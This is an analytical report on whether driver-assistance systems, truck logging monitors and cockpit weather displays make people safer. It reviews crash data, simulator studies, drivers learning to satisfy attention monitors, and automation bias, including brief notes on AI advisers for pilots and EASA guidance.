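Drivers could pay less attention and still be safer if partial automation prevented enough crashes by itself. IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash records and insurance claims that it prevents crashes. The institute's president, David Harkey, compares partial automation to conveniences such as power windows and heated seats.

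The insurance evidence comes from the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS. In Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019, collision warning and automatic emergency braking together reduced claims for damage to other vehicles by 8 percent. Nissan's partial automation, ProPILOT Assist, brought no additional benefit. In BMWs, the reduction was 13 percent with warning and braking. It was 25 percent in those that also had adaptive cruise control, but lane centring brought no significant further reduction. The gain from cruise control is doubtful, because BMWs with cruise control also had a more capable braking system.

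Claims data include many bumps in car parks, which could hide a benefit on motorways. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore examined police-reported crashes in 17 US states and counted only the kinds that partial automation should prevent. The next table compares Rogues with ProPILOT Assist to Rogues with only the relevant crash avoidance system. That system was automatic braking for rear-end crashes and lane departure prevention for the other crash types.

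| Type of crash | Motorways and similar roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or less |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | 26 percent fewer | 43 percent fewer |
| Leaving the lane | 25 percent fewer | 31 percent fewer |

The reduction was larger on slow roads, where ProPILOT Assist was mostly off, so the system can hardly have caused that larger reduction. Drivers seldom use it on those roads, and below 37 mph its lane centring works only when there is a vehicle ahead to follow. Without this comparison, the motorway results would make the system look like a substantial safety improvement.

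Better headlights may explain part of the difference in crashes. Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have them, and on motorways these cars' advantage in lane departure crashes was greatest in the dark. Headlights are a weaker explanation for the difference in rear-end crashes, since drivers can see the tail lights of the car ahead, so the people who paid for ProPILOT Assist may also have been more careful drivers.

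The slow-road comparison is also flawed, because Cicchino knew how far the cars travelled in total but not how far on each type of road. If owners with ProPILOT Assist did more of their driving on motorways, they would have fewer crashes on slow roads because they spent less time there, and the study would understate any benefit on motorways. The comparison therefore shows that the apparent benefit is unreliable, but not that the true benefit is zero.

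BMWs with partial automation had an 11 percent lower rate of lane departure crashes on motorways than those with lane departure prevention alone, but the confidence interval ran from 32 percent lower to 17 percent higher. By contrast, collision warning and automatic braking roughly halved the rate at which Nissan Rogues hit the vehicle ahead on motorways.

Partial automation could also prevent only a small share of crashes. Rear-end and unintentional lane departure crashes on interstate highways, the kinds it might prevent, made up 6 percent of police-reported US crashes in 2021. If drivers used partial automation for half their distance on those roads, it could prevent at most about 3 percent of all crashes, including many that automatic braking would prevent anyway.

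Like the Texas study, these crash records can't show whether drivers' behavior offset a safety benefit. Partial automation might have prevented some crashes while distracted drivers caused others, or it might have added little to automatic braking because the two rely on similar sensors.

The cars in these studies date from 2013 to 2019. Newer systems may do better, but recent work hasn't settled this. In *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, a presentation from the US regulator NHTSA, Espeland (2026) gives descriptive statistics on reported crashes and expressly makes no safety claims. To calculate a crash rate from such counts, a researcher would need to know how far people drove with the system on.

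Ian Reagan of IIHS said in 2020 that investigators had named driver disengagement as a major factor in every fatal partial automation crash whose investigation the institute had seen. These crashes and the BlueCruise crashes discussed in the next section show that inattention can kill, but not that it makes partial automation more dangerous than manual driving, because nobody investigates the trips on which the system kept a distracted driver in the lane.

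### Evidence that drivers keep watching

The Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (2022) reports a more encouraging result from a driving simulator. Researchers divided 48 drivers into four equal groups, with lane keeping, a form of adaptive cruise control, both, or neither. Everyone drove the same 18.5-mile (30 km) loop in four sessions over about two weeks.

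At first, all the groups spent about the same share of their time looking through the windscreen. In later sessions, the groups with cruise control looked at the road more than the others, apparently because they no longer needed to check the speedometer. Automating part of the driving can therefore free attention for the rest.

In the first and last sessions, either a deer ran across the road or a barrel rolled off a truck. If the drivers had become complacent, more of those with assistance should have crashed in the last session.

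| Group (12 drivers each) | Crashed in session 1 | Crashed in session 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 11 | 9 |
| Lane keeping | 9 | 11 |
| Cruise control | 11 | 9 |
| Both | 12 | 8 |

None of the changes was statistically significant. The study found no sign that practice with cruise control, alone or with lane keeping, impaired emergency responses, but the emergencies were too hard to be a good test. More than 80 percent of drivers crashed, including 11 of the 12 without assistance in the first session. If most attentive drivers can't avoid the deer, the number of crashes is a poor measure of attention. Drivers who had already met one emergency may also have been expecting another.

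The lane keeping was also much weaker than Pilot Assist. It vibrated the seat near the edge of the lane and steered gently only once the car crossed the line, so even drivers with both systems had to keep steering and had much less opportunity to pick up a phone than someone whose car steers continuously. Their ratings of the technology stayed roughly neutral throughout, so they may never have developed the over-trust that leads to complacency.

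The Department for Transport also describes several road studies that recorded brain activity or other physical signs and found people about as engaged with partial automation as in manual driving. In another road study, Tesla owners kept their eyes on the road 89 percent of the time with Autopilot on. Results on mental workload are mixed, but most studies found little or no difference from manual driving.

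Experience may explain part of the disagreement. The road studies that found no loss of engagement recruited people who had never used partial automation, and novelty may have kept them alert. The Pilot Assist and Dunn studies found reduced attention mostly among people who had time to get used to the automation, though group C is an exception.

The department found overall that drivers pay less attention, monitor less and are less vigilant with partial automation than in manual driving. The evidence supports this fairly well, but most of the studies had between 20 and 100 participants, and only one was in the UK. It is much less clear how many crashes result. A company that tries partial automation for a fortnight could easily miss the problem, because many of its drivers would still be in the cautious period.

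## Do people learn to satisfy the monitor instead of driving safely?

Carmakers and fleet managers often respond to inattention and risky driving by adding a monitor that warns or penalises drivers when a reading crosses a limit. The reading, such as hours at the wheel or force on the steering wheel, is only a proxy for safe driving.

Drivers can satisfy a monitor in two ways without becoming safer. They may change the behaviour it measures but take more risks elsewhere. A courier whose company penalises long shifts, for example, might speed to finish on time. Or drivers may produce the right reading without the behaviour it is meant to indicate, such as by keeping a hand on the wheel while reading a message. The courier's company could measure speed too, but measuring more things won't help much if a hand on the wheel no longer indicates attention.

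Drivers can do either of these without intending to. In the Pennsylvania telematics trial, a generous grade for phone use may have led people to work on their speeding and braking instead.

### Shorter hours and faster trucks

Since 18 December 2017, US regulators have required nearly all truck drivers to record their working hours with an electronic logging device, which is harder to falsify than a paper log. The aim was to keep tired drivers off the road. According to the University of Arkansas's Walton College, the government estimated that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

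Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested whether it did. They used records of four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the rule changed little for them. The researchers therefore compared the change at smaller carriers with that at eight large ones over the same period.

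Drivers did comply better with the limits on their hours. The researchers describe an earlier version of their analysis in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* Before the rule, inspectors found an intentional hours violation, such as a false log, in 10.6 percent of inspections of independent owner-operators. The share fell to 8.0 percent when the rule took effect and to 6.0 percent after strict enforcement began in April 2018. The table shows that other violations rose in roughly the first eight months of 2018 compared with the same months of 2017.

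| Type of carrier | Unsafe-driving violations per week | Crashes per week |
|---|---|---|
| Independent owner-operators | Up 43 percent | Up 11.6 percent |
| Two to six trucks | Up 19 percent | Similar rise |
| Large carriers | Up 6.5 percent | Slight fall, not significant |

These are raw counts. In the published comparison, carriers with a single truck had 43 percent fewer hours violations after the rule and 26 percent more unsafe-driving violations. Unsafe-driving violations include speeding, following too closely and changing lanes too often. Crashes at small carriers did not fall relative to those at large carriers, and may have risen.

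As a rough calculation, suppose crashes caused by long hours fall by 43 percent and crashes caused by unsafe driving rise by 26 percent, matching the changes in violations. Total crashes would then rise if unsafe driving originally caused more than about 1.7 times as many crashes as long hours did (0.43 ÷ 0.26). Walton College notes that earlier research found a fairly limited link between fatigue and fatal truck crashes, and a much stronger link between unsafe driving and those crashes.

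### Why the drivers hurried

Scott and colleagues call this "offense displacement", a criminology term for offenders switching to a different offence when the police watch for the first one. Truck drivers probably switched because they had less time to cover the same route.

Suppose a driver used to spend 12 hours covering 660 miles (about 1,060 km) but wrote 11 hours, the legal daily maximum, in the paper log. The driver spent three hours on 90 miles of slow urban roads and covered the other 570 miles in nine hours, at an average of 63 mph (102 km/h). With an electronic log, the driver has only eight hours for those 570 miles and must average 71 mph (115 km/h).

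Most of these drivers are paid for what they deliver, so a shorter day can also mean less pay. In *ELD Mandate* (Lockridge, 2022), Andrew Balthrop says that a dashboard device showing 20 minutes left gives drivers a reason to rush. Small carriers are more exposed to this pressure because their drivers often have to wait while a customer loads or unloads the truck, whereas a large carrier can leave one trailer and collect another. Karen Levy, who wrote a book about the devices, says in Truckers News' *New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers* that many drivers see these waits and low pay as the industry's real problems.

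Drivers with electronic logs take more risk because they have lost time, which isn't risk compensation in the strict sense. A log doesn't protect a driver in a crash or warn of one, so it gives them little reason to feel safer. Being better rested might make drivers feel more able to speed. Researchers could test this explanation by looking at drivers whose routes always fitted within the legal hours. If time pressure is the cause instead, those drivers should not have started to speed.

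An operator needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. Telling drivers that speeding is dangerous doesn't relieve the pressure of a delivery deadline, but a later deadline or pay for waiting time might. Scott and colleagues suggested that regulators make the hours rules more flexible, so that small carriers lose less time to delays at loading docks.

### How strong is the trucking evidence?

The rise in violations is better established than any rise in crashes. Small carriers may have driven more miles in 2018, which would produce more crashes even if each mile was as safe as before. The researchers allowed for national freight volumes and newly registered carriers, but neither measures how far small carriers' trucks travelled. The 1,844 crashes the government expected the rule to prevent were a small share of all US truck crashes, so the rule could have worked as planned without a visible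 drop in the total.

Some critics told Lockridge's magazine that the study should have counted only crashes caused by fatigue. Balthrop replied that these are hard to measure. Counting only them would also be the wrong way to judge the rule as a whole, because they could fall while crashes caused by speeding rose by more.

Steve Bryan, chief executive of the data firm Vigillo, disputed the finding on speeding but not the one on crashes. He told the trade magazine CCJ that speeding violations across the industry fell dramatically from the eight months before strict enforcement began to the eight months after. Bryan credits telematics systems, which carriers often bought along with their logging devices and which let managers see how fast each truck was going. LPE Project's *labor under many eyes* similarly describes the government's rule as the backbone for much wider monitoring by companies.

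Both sides could be right if managers got drivers in larger fleets to slow down while owner-operators, who have no manager, sped up. Alex Scott said in FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects* that speeding tickets rose for "the smaller guys". The two accounts are still hard to reconcile because unsafe-driving violations did not fall at large carriers, although speeding could have fallen while other violations rose.

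Scott and colleagues have the stronger design. They had a comparison group and their raw counts covered the same months in each year, whereas Bryan had no comparison group and compared August through March with April through November. But Bryan's explanation is plausible. If Bryan is right, a company that limits hours can prevent some of the displacement by monitoring speed too.

### Learning when Autopilot complains

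Electronic logs at least measure working hours fairly accurately. Monitoring drivers during partial automation is harder because no sensor can measure attention directly.

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied 14 people who had never used partial automation. Researchers from IIHS and MIT trained them and lent each a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, monitored attention only by measuring the turning force on the steering wheel. The cars had a camera facing the driver, but their 2021 and 2022 software didn't use it to monitor attention. The results come from an older monitor and may not apply to Tesla's current one.

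When the sensor detected too little force, a silent message appeared on the car's central screen. If the driver didn't respond, the system added increasingly urgent alarms. As a last resort, it slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The drivers covered 12,161 miles (about 19,600 km) with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. All but 72 went no further than the silent message.

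| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 1 |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80 percent | 43 percent |

Initial reminders rose by 26 percent and escalated warnings fell by 64 percent. The drivers seem to have learned how long they had before the alarms started, and to have responded in time. They also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner.

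The 26 percent rise probably understates how much the drivers changed. In the first week, most reminders came when the driver was touching the wheel but not turning it hard enough for the sensor to detect. Based on the first and last rows of the table, reminders given while both hands were off the wheel more than tripled, from about 52 per 1,000 miles in week 1 to about 189 in week 4. These figures are rough because the video didn't always show the driver's hands.

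Mueller and colleagues also examined what drivers did from 10 seconds before each warning to 10 seconds after it. Around initial reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. The share of time spent on activities unrelated to driving, such as using a phone or eating, rose by 9 points.

The evidence about where drivers looked is weaker. Glances away from both the road and the car's screen rose by 9 points, but glances at the screen fell by 8 points, so the time spent looking at the road probably changed little. The researchers also had no usable gaze data for about a third of the initial reminders, because of darkness, sunglasses and similar problems.

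The fall in escalated warnings depends on a few drivers. One had 12 of the 16 lockouts, and three others had the remaining four. But the driver with 12 had fewer lockouts and responded faster as the month went on, so the penalty may have worked on the person who most needed it.

In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, says people learn to do whatever a system trains them to think of as paying attention. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, considers the systems' reminders very effective at changing behaviour, but says carmakers need better safeguards to turn this into attentive driving.

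The drivers seem to have exchanged a few long lapses for many short ones, which could be an improvement. Suppose a driver must react to a hazard within three seconds after it appears. During a single 20-second lapse, the driver will notice too late any hazard that appears in the first 17 seconds. If the driver instead looks away five times for four seconds each, this will happen only with hazards that appear in the first second of each lapse, a total of five seconds.

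But this assumes that the driver notices the hazard immediately on looking up. If the driver looks at the road too briefly to notice it, five short lapses are little better than one long one. IIHS similarly argues that short lapses can become so frequent that the time between them has little value. The study can't show whether the drivers ended up safer, because it didn't measure their attention over whole trips and they drove too few miles to compare crash rates.

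### Two fatal crashes with a camera watching the driver

A camera that follows the driver's eyes comes closer to measuring attention than a sensor in the steering wheel, but it can also classify an inattentive driver as attentive. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives two examples. Both are night-time crashes in 2024 in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit stationary cars while using BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some motorways.

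In these cars, the monitor warned drivers who looked away from the road for more than five seconds at a time. A brief glance ahead restarted the count.

In San Antonio, the driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. In the five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road three times, for a total of one second. The monitor rated him attentive throughout. It had warned him twice in the previous half minute, when he looked away for longer, and the NTSB estimates that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away. The road was straight and lit, and he could have seen the stopped car for about 12 seconds.

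The NTSB cites laboratory research that helps explain why the driver's glances were not enough. When only 1 percent of the road scenes in an experiment contained a sudden hazard, people who got a brief look at each scene missed 57 percent of the hazards. A driver on a quiet motorway at night has even less reason to expect a stopped car.

In Philadelphia, the monitor recorded the driver looking ahead throughout the last five seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence. But a picture from the same camera showed her holding what looked like a phone. Investigators tested a similar car and found that its monitor couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in the same line of sight. They had no access to her phone's contents, so they concluded only that she was probably using it.

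Inattention was one of several factors that the NTSB identified:

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| People killed | 1 | 2 |
| Distraction of the Ford driver | Probably the navigation screen | Probably a phone |
| Overreliance on BlueCruise | Yes | Yes, together with misuse |
| Impairment | Driver of the stopped car had drunk heavily, which may be why it was there | Ford driver had drunk alcohol, and cannabis may have worsened the effect |
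| Speed of the Ford | About 75 mph, limit 70 | About 72 mph, limit 45 |
| Automatic braking | Did not activate | Did not activate |

The cars' automatic braking probably could not have stopped for a stationary car at night and at motorway speed. Ford also designed the adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling at more than 65 mph, because it might brake for a sign or a bridge by mistake. An attentive driver was therefore the main safeguard in both crashes.

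The NTSB interviewed neither driver, so it had to infer overreliance from their behaviour. The San Antonio driver told Ford that he was definitely paying attention to the road. People driving manually also hit stopped cars while looking at a navigation screen, and the Philadelphia driver might have crashed in any car, because her estimated blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit.

The Autopilot drivers seem to have learned to satisfy the monitor, but these crashes don't show that either driver had. Anyone reading a map while driving looks back and forth between the map and the road, and the San Antonio driver may not have known that his glances were restarting a timer. The NTSB wants carmakers to count short glances away over a longer period, which would catch this pattern whether or not the driver intended it.

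Speed was a separate problem in Philadelphia. A driver's gaze could meet the monitor's requirements while the car was going 27 mph (43 km/h) over the limit in a work zone. BlueCruise could work with cruise control that follows speed limits, but drivers could leave that feature off or set it to allow up to 20 mph above the limit. At 45 mph, the driver would have had a clear view of the stopped cars for up to 7.9 seconds instead of about 5, and the car's warning and braking systems would have been more likely to help.

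## Do better cockpit aids lead pilots into greater danger?

The aids that researchers have studied most in light aircraft show pilots more of the danger ahead. They don't penalise pilots or take over the flying, so the decision stays with the pilot. A pilot with a radar picture of a thunderstorm can use it to keep well clear, or to pass closer than before and arrive on time.

### Weather displays and the gaps between storms

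*The Effects of NEXRAD Graphical Data Resolution and Direct Weather Viewing* (Beringer and Ball, 2004) describes an experiment in which 32 light-aircraft pilots flew a simulator at the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Each pilot set out for Albuquerque, New Mexico, as heavy rain moved into the area, and had to decide whether to continue or divert. Three groups of eight had a moving map that showed weather radar in squares 2, 4 or 8 km wide, with a different size for each group. The fourth group had the map without radar. All the pilots could also see the weather through the windscreen.

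US guidance is for pilots to stay at least 20 miles from a severe thunderstorm. The researchers used nautical miles, so their limit was 37 km.

| Radar image (8 pilots each) | Diverted to another airport | Flew within 20 nautical miles of the storm | Flew within 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km squares | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 km squares | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 km squares | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| No radar | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Pilots with the sharpest images spent more of the cruise looking at the map than those with the coarsest images or none. They also took longer than the 4 km group to decide what to do, hoping the weather would improve. When pilots judged a series of still images after the flight, sharper ones generally led them to put off diverting. Beringer and Ball conclude that sharp images encourage pilots to "shoot the gap" between areas of heavy rain.

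But pilots with no radar were the most likely to continue to Albuquerque, and they flew about as close to the storm as those with the sharpest images. The differences in distance between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. The experiment gives some reason to worry about sharp images, but little reason to think pilots would be safer without a display.

The coarse images may have kept pilots away because they exaggerated the storm. The software gave each large square the colour of the heaviest rain anywhere inside it, so one red square 2 km wide could make an area 16 times as large appear red. This could hide gaps that were plain on the sharp image.

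Flying through such a gap is dangerous because the radar picture is old. Beringer and Ball note that an image reaches the cockpit at least 6 or 7 minutes after the radar scan and may be 12 to 14 minutes old before the next one replaces it. In 14 minutes, a storm moving at 25 knots (46 km/h) travels almost 6 nautical miles. If it is moving across the aircraft's path, a pilot who aims for the middle of a 10-mile gap on the screen is heading into the rain. The same error matters much less to a pilot who plans to pass 20 miles from the storm.

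*Training General Aviation Pilots for Convective Weather Situations* (Blickensderfer, Lanicci and colleagues, 2015) puts the delay in cockpit weather displays at up to 20 minutes. It also describes an earlier study by Latorella and Chamberlain, in which such a display reduced the risk that pilots perceived in flying near storms. Pilots may therefore feel safer because of out-of-date weather information.

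Many pilots don't know about the delay. The FAA let visitors to a 2018 air show in Florida try a simulator that demonstrated it, and many were surprised to find themselves in a simulated thunderstorm or low visibility. Hughes (2018), a writer for the agency, reports that most of them had not known about the displays' delays and other limits. These pilots misjudged the device rather than knowingly trading safety for time.

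*The Effect of NEXRAD Image Looping and National Convective Weather Forecast Product* (Burgess and Thomas, 2004) describes a NASA-sponsored experiment that divided 48 pilots into three equal groups. One group had only conventional weather reports, another had a display that replayed recent radar images as a loop, and the third had radar with a storm forecast drawn over it. Both displays significantly improved pilots' awareness of the situation. But according to a later FAA review of the experiment, the groups did not differ meaningfully in how close they flew to the storms, and all three flew too close.

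### Can training or a reminder keep pilots further away?

Ball (2008), in *The Impact of Training on General Aviation Pilots' Ability to Make Strategic Weather-Related Decisions*, tested 57 pilots in the FAA's simulator. Before the flight, they looked at six radar images of a storm approaching their destination. Ball classed pilots who said they would still try to land there as risk-prone, and those who said they would divert as cautious. Some pilots in each category then flew without radar images, some with them, and some with them after a lesson. The lesson's 38 slides explained the display's limits and told pilots not to use it to pick a way through a storm.

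| Group | Average closest distance, risk-prone pilots | Average closest distance, cautious pilots |
|---|---|---|
| No radar images | 10.0 nautical miles (7 pilots) | 62.3 nautical miles (6 pilots) |
| Radar images | 10.2 (9 pilots) | 42.9 (13 pilots) |
| Radar images and the lesson | 31.3 (9 pilots) | 31.3 (13 pilots) |

Ball counted a flight as risky if the pilot tried to get through the storm or passed within 20 nautical miles of it. All nine risk-prone pilots who had radar images but no lesson flew riskily, compared with four of nine who had both. The images made almost no difference to how close the risk-prone pilots flew, so the display doesn't seem to have caused the danger for them.

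The cautious pilots might have compensated. On average, they flew closer to storms with radar images than without, and four of the 13 with images flew riskily, compared with none of the six without them. This fits the prediction that careful people have the most room to become less cautious. But distances varied so much within each group that the difference in averages was not significant. Ball also points out that a pilot who passes 43 miles from a storm instead of 62 may just be taking a more efficient route.

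The lesson had a large effect on risk-prone pilots, but they flew soon after an instructor had shown them slides on what to do, and they flew at the agency that wrote the guidance. Ball couldn't tell whether the lesson had improved their use of the display or made storms seem more dangerous. Blickensderfer and colleagues tested a two-hour course on radar displays with 91 pilots and found improved scores on written tests and flight scenarios. The testing took place on the same day as the course, so neither study shows how pilots fly months later.

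The display also changed where pilots got their information. Pilots without radar images asked for weather by radio about eight times per flight, while untrained pilots who had the images asked only two or three times. They may have relied on the screen for part of the search for bad weather. But the screen also gave them airport weather reports, so they didn't necessarily know less because they made fewer radio calls.

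Later FAA researchers tried reminding pilots during the flight. In *General Aviation Pilot Situation Assessment and Decision-Making During Flights in Deteriorating Visibility Conditions* (2019), Ahlstrom, Racine and colleagues randomly assigned 95 pilots to fly a simulated route in Alaska with or without a weather display. The display drew a blue line from the aircraft to any area of heavy rain or forecast poor visibility within 20 nautical miles. Visibility on the route fell from 25 nautical miles to 1, too little to fly by sight.

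Eight of the 46 pilots with the display entered the area of worst visibility before deciding what to do, compared with 15 of the 49 without it. One pilot with the display then continued to the destination, compared with six without it. Pilots with the display also tuned in to airport weather broadcasts more often, the reverse of what Ball found. This shows that an aid can prompt people to look for more information. This one may have done so because it alerted pilots to a problem without giving them a solution.

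Pilots with the display came within an average of 17.4 miles of the storm, compared with 17.9 for those without it. This could be slight risk compensation, but the route followed a narrow passage between mountains, which may have left pilots little room to choose their distance. The trial also had no group with an ordinary weather display, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the reminder.

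Ahlstrom and Racine (2020), in *An Assessment of Time-Based Active Reminders on Weather Related Behavior*, replaced the line with a clock that counted down to the 20-mile limit, since pilots usually plan in minutes. The clock appeared 10 miles before the limit for half of the 50 pilots and 20 miles before it for the rest, but the extra notice made no important difference. The pilots' average closest distance to the storm was probably between 10 and 17 miles, even though the researchers had told everyone about the 20-mile guidance. In this version, pilots who continued north couldn't stay 20 miles from the storm, so their distance is again weak evidence of whether they ignored the clock.

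### Fatal accidents in aircraft with electronic displays

Pilots in simulators face no risk of dying, so accident records are a useful check on simulator studies. By 2006, more than 90 percent of new piston-engined light aircraft had glass cockpits, which use electronic displays instead of dials. To test whether glass cockpits had made flying safer, the NTSB compared single-engine aircraft built from 2002 to 2006 with and without them, counting accidents through 2008.

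| | Electronic displays | Conventional instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 5,516 | 2,848 |
| Accidents | 125 | 141 |
| Fatal accidents | 39 | 23 |
| Share of accidents that were fatal | 31 percent | 16 percent |
| Fatal accidents per 1,000 aircraft | 7.1 | 8.1 |

The last two rows, which follow from the others, show that a larger share of accidents were fatal in aircraft with displays mainly because those aircraft had far fewer minor accidents. But they flew fewer hours a year, so counting accidents per aircraft makes them look safer than counting accidents per hour would. Flight instructor Max Trescott's blog post *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training* gives fatal accident rates per 100,000 hours of 1.03 with displays and 0.43 without. Total accident rates per hour were roughly the same over the two years for which the NTSB had data on hours flown.

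In a presentation for the manufacturers' association, *Introduction of Integrated Cockpit Avionics In Light General Aviation Airplanes*, Hennig (2012) hypothesizes that pilots use the better information to take on harder flights, which offsets the equipment's benefit. This explanation is convenient for manufacturers because it would imply that the displays work.

The flights differed. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter to the FAA about the study, explains that aircraft with conventional instruments did more of the flight training. Many of their accidents happened during take-off or landing, at speeds low enough for the people aboard to survive. Aircraft with displays made longer trips and spent more time flying on instruments, as pilots do in cloud.

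This could produce the whole difference even if the displays had no effect. As an invented example, suppose that 10 percent of accidents on training flights and 40 percent of those on long trips are fatal. If long trips account for 20 percent of the accidents in one group of aircraft and 70 percent in the other, and training flights account for the rest, then 16 percent of accidents in the first group and 31 percent in the second would be fatal, the same as in the table.

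The flights may have differed because of risk compensation. A pilot who would once have stayed at home on a cloudy day might now set off because of the display. But flying schools may also have bought more of the conventional aircraft, while people who already made long trips bought those with electronic displays. The accident records can't distinguish these explanations. Researchers could test them by following pilots who switch to electronic displays and recording which flights they make and which they cancel.

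Differences in the type of flight may not explain the whole gap in fatal accident rates. AeroSafety World's *No Measurable Improvement* (2010), a magazine summary of the study, reports that aircraft with displays had higher rates by day and by night, and in both clear weather and cloud. The two groups had equally low rates on training flights, but aircraft with displays had a higher rate on personal and business trips. These categories are broad, however, and a personal flight in clear weather could be a short hop or a five-hour journey over mountains.

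Pilots in the accidents with displays were older and had more flying hours and higher qualifications, so general inexperience is an unlikely explanation. They may still have been new to the equipment. The records don't show whether they were, because they list hours in each aircraft model without separating the two kinds of cockpit. The FAA didn't cover electronic displays in its written tests or require training on particular ones.

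Cockpit aids can create danger even when pilots take no extra risks. In a 2007 accident in New Mexico, a blocked air-pressure tube caused the pilot to lose the airspeed, altitude and rate-of-climb readings all at once. In a conventional cockpit, the blockage would have affected only the airspeed indicator. The display showed that a computer had failed, but not why or whether the pilot could fix the problem in flight.

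The gap between 31 and 16 percent is probably not due to chance, because a gap that large would appear less than 1 percent of the time if the true shares were equal. The hourly rates are much weaker evidence, because they rest on few fatal accidents and on flight hours that owners reported in an FAA survey for 2006 and 2007. If owners of aircraft with displays had reported 20 percent too few hours, their calculated accident rate would be 25 percent too high.

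The evidence on hitting the ground is also mixed. Collisions with terrain made up 16 percent of accidents in aircraft with displays and 8 percent in aircraft without them, although many displays include a terrain map. Yet Hennig shows that the rate at which US general aviation pilots flew working aircraft into the ground fell from 0.23 to 0.12 accidents per 100,000 hours between 2001 and 2009, as electronic aids spread. Other changes could have caused that fall, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that pilots took enough extra risk to cancel all the benefit of terrain information.

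The NTSB studied aircraft from the first years of the technology and concluded that the displays had not yet brought the expected improvement in safety. This is consistent with an offset near 1, but also with displays that helped a little while undertrained pilots misread them.

### How cockpit automation changes what people check

Other experiments tested whether people keep watching instruments that an automated system is also monitoring. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave 40 volunteers a simplified flight task over four half-hour sessions. In the first of two experiments, people steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in whenever it missed a fault. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and kept changing for others.

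People with the steady automation caught about 33 percent of its failures, compared with 82 percent for those whose automation varied. The gap opened after about 20 minutes. In the second experiment, people only had to watch the gauges, and they caught failures efficiently with either kind of automation. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having other tasks, as pilots nearly always do.

To measure automation bias, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked 80 students to fly a simple simulation and respond to events on the instruments. Half had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid that prompted them when an event occurred. When the aid failed to prompt them, they responded correctly 59 percent of the time. Students without the aid responded correctly to the same events 97 percent of the time.

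These figures give a rough idea of how good such an aid has to be. People working alone missed 3 percent of events. People with the aid missed 41 percent of whatever it missed, so even if they acted on every correct prompt, it would have to catch about 93 percent of events by itself before they did better with it than without:

1 − (0.03 ÷ 0.41) = 0.93

In a 1998 simulator study of 25 airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots missed about 55 percent of the events that the automation failed to report. They also shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the other engine readings were normal. The study had no comparison group flying without automation, so we can't tell how many of the errors the automation caused.

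None of these systems used AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of similar bias in people who use AI to make decisions, including medical ones, but notes that the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker bias, or none, when experts did tasks that matched their real work. Many of the studies with stronger bias used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. Pilots have better reasons to check, so an airline shouldn't assume that the students' error rate applies to its crews.

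### AI advisers in the cockpit

There is little direct evidence on pilots with AI advisers. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) describes a language model that guides pilots through preflight tasks and adjusts its guidance to their mental workload. Eight pilots did these tasks in a virtual-reality cockpit with adaptive guidance, randomly varied guidance, or no such guidance. The results offer initial evidence that the adaptive guidance helps pilots manage their workload. But preflight tasks take place on the ground, and the trial did not test whether pilots would accept bad advice or fly into worse weather.

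*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to answering this question. In the study, 32 professional pilots chose where to divert with different kinds of AI support. One kind recommended airports, and another continuously pointed out relevant information so pilots could form their own view. Pilots decided faster when they had both. The continuous support also helped them think beyond what the system covered, although recommendations could interrupt this thinking.

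Neither study measures how much of an AI adviser's safety benefit pilots would offset by taking more risks. An experiment to measure this would need a group without the adviser and some flights on which its advice was wrong. It would also need to let pilots decide whether to take off, because the NTSB's records suggest that much of the danger depends on which flights people choose to make.

European regulators are writing rules before this evidence exists. In November 2025 EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, proposed guidance on trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the guidance covers AI that assists people, AI that works with them as a team, and human factors. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for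 particular parts of aviation. In September, a conference paper by EASA (2026) still called the first document a proposed amendment.

The guidance is meant to match the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 14 of the act requires providers to enable human overseers "to remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on a system. Awareness may not be enough, since Ahlstrom and colleagues found that 91 percent of their pilots agreed with the 20-mile guidance, yet nearly all of them flew closer to the storm than that.

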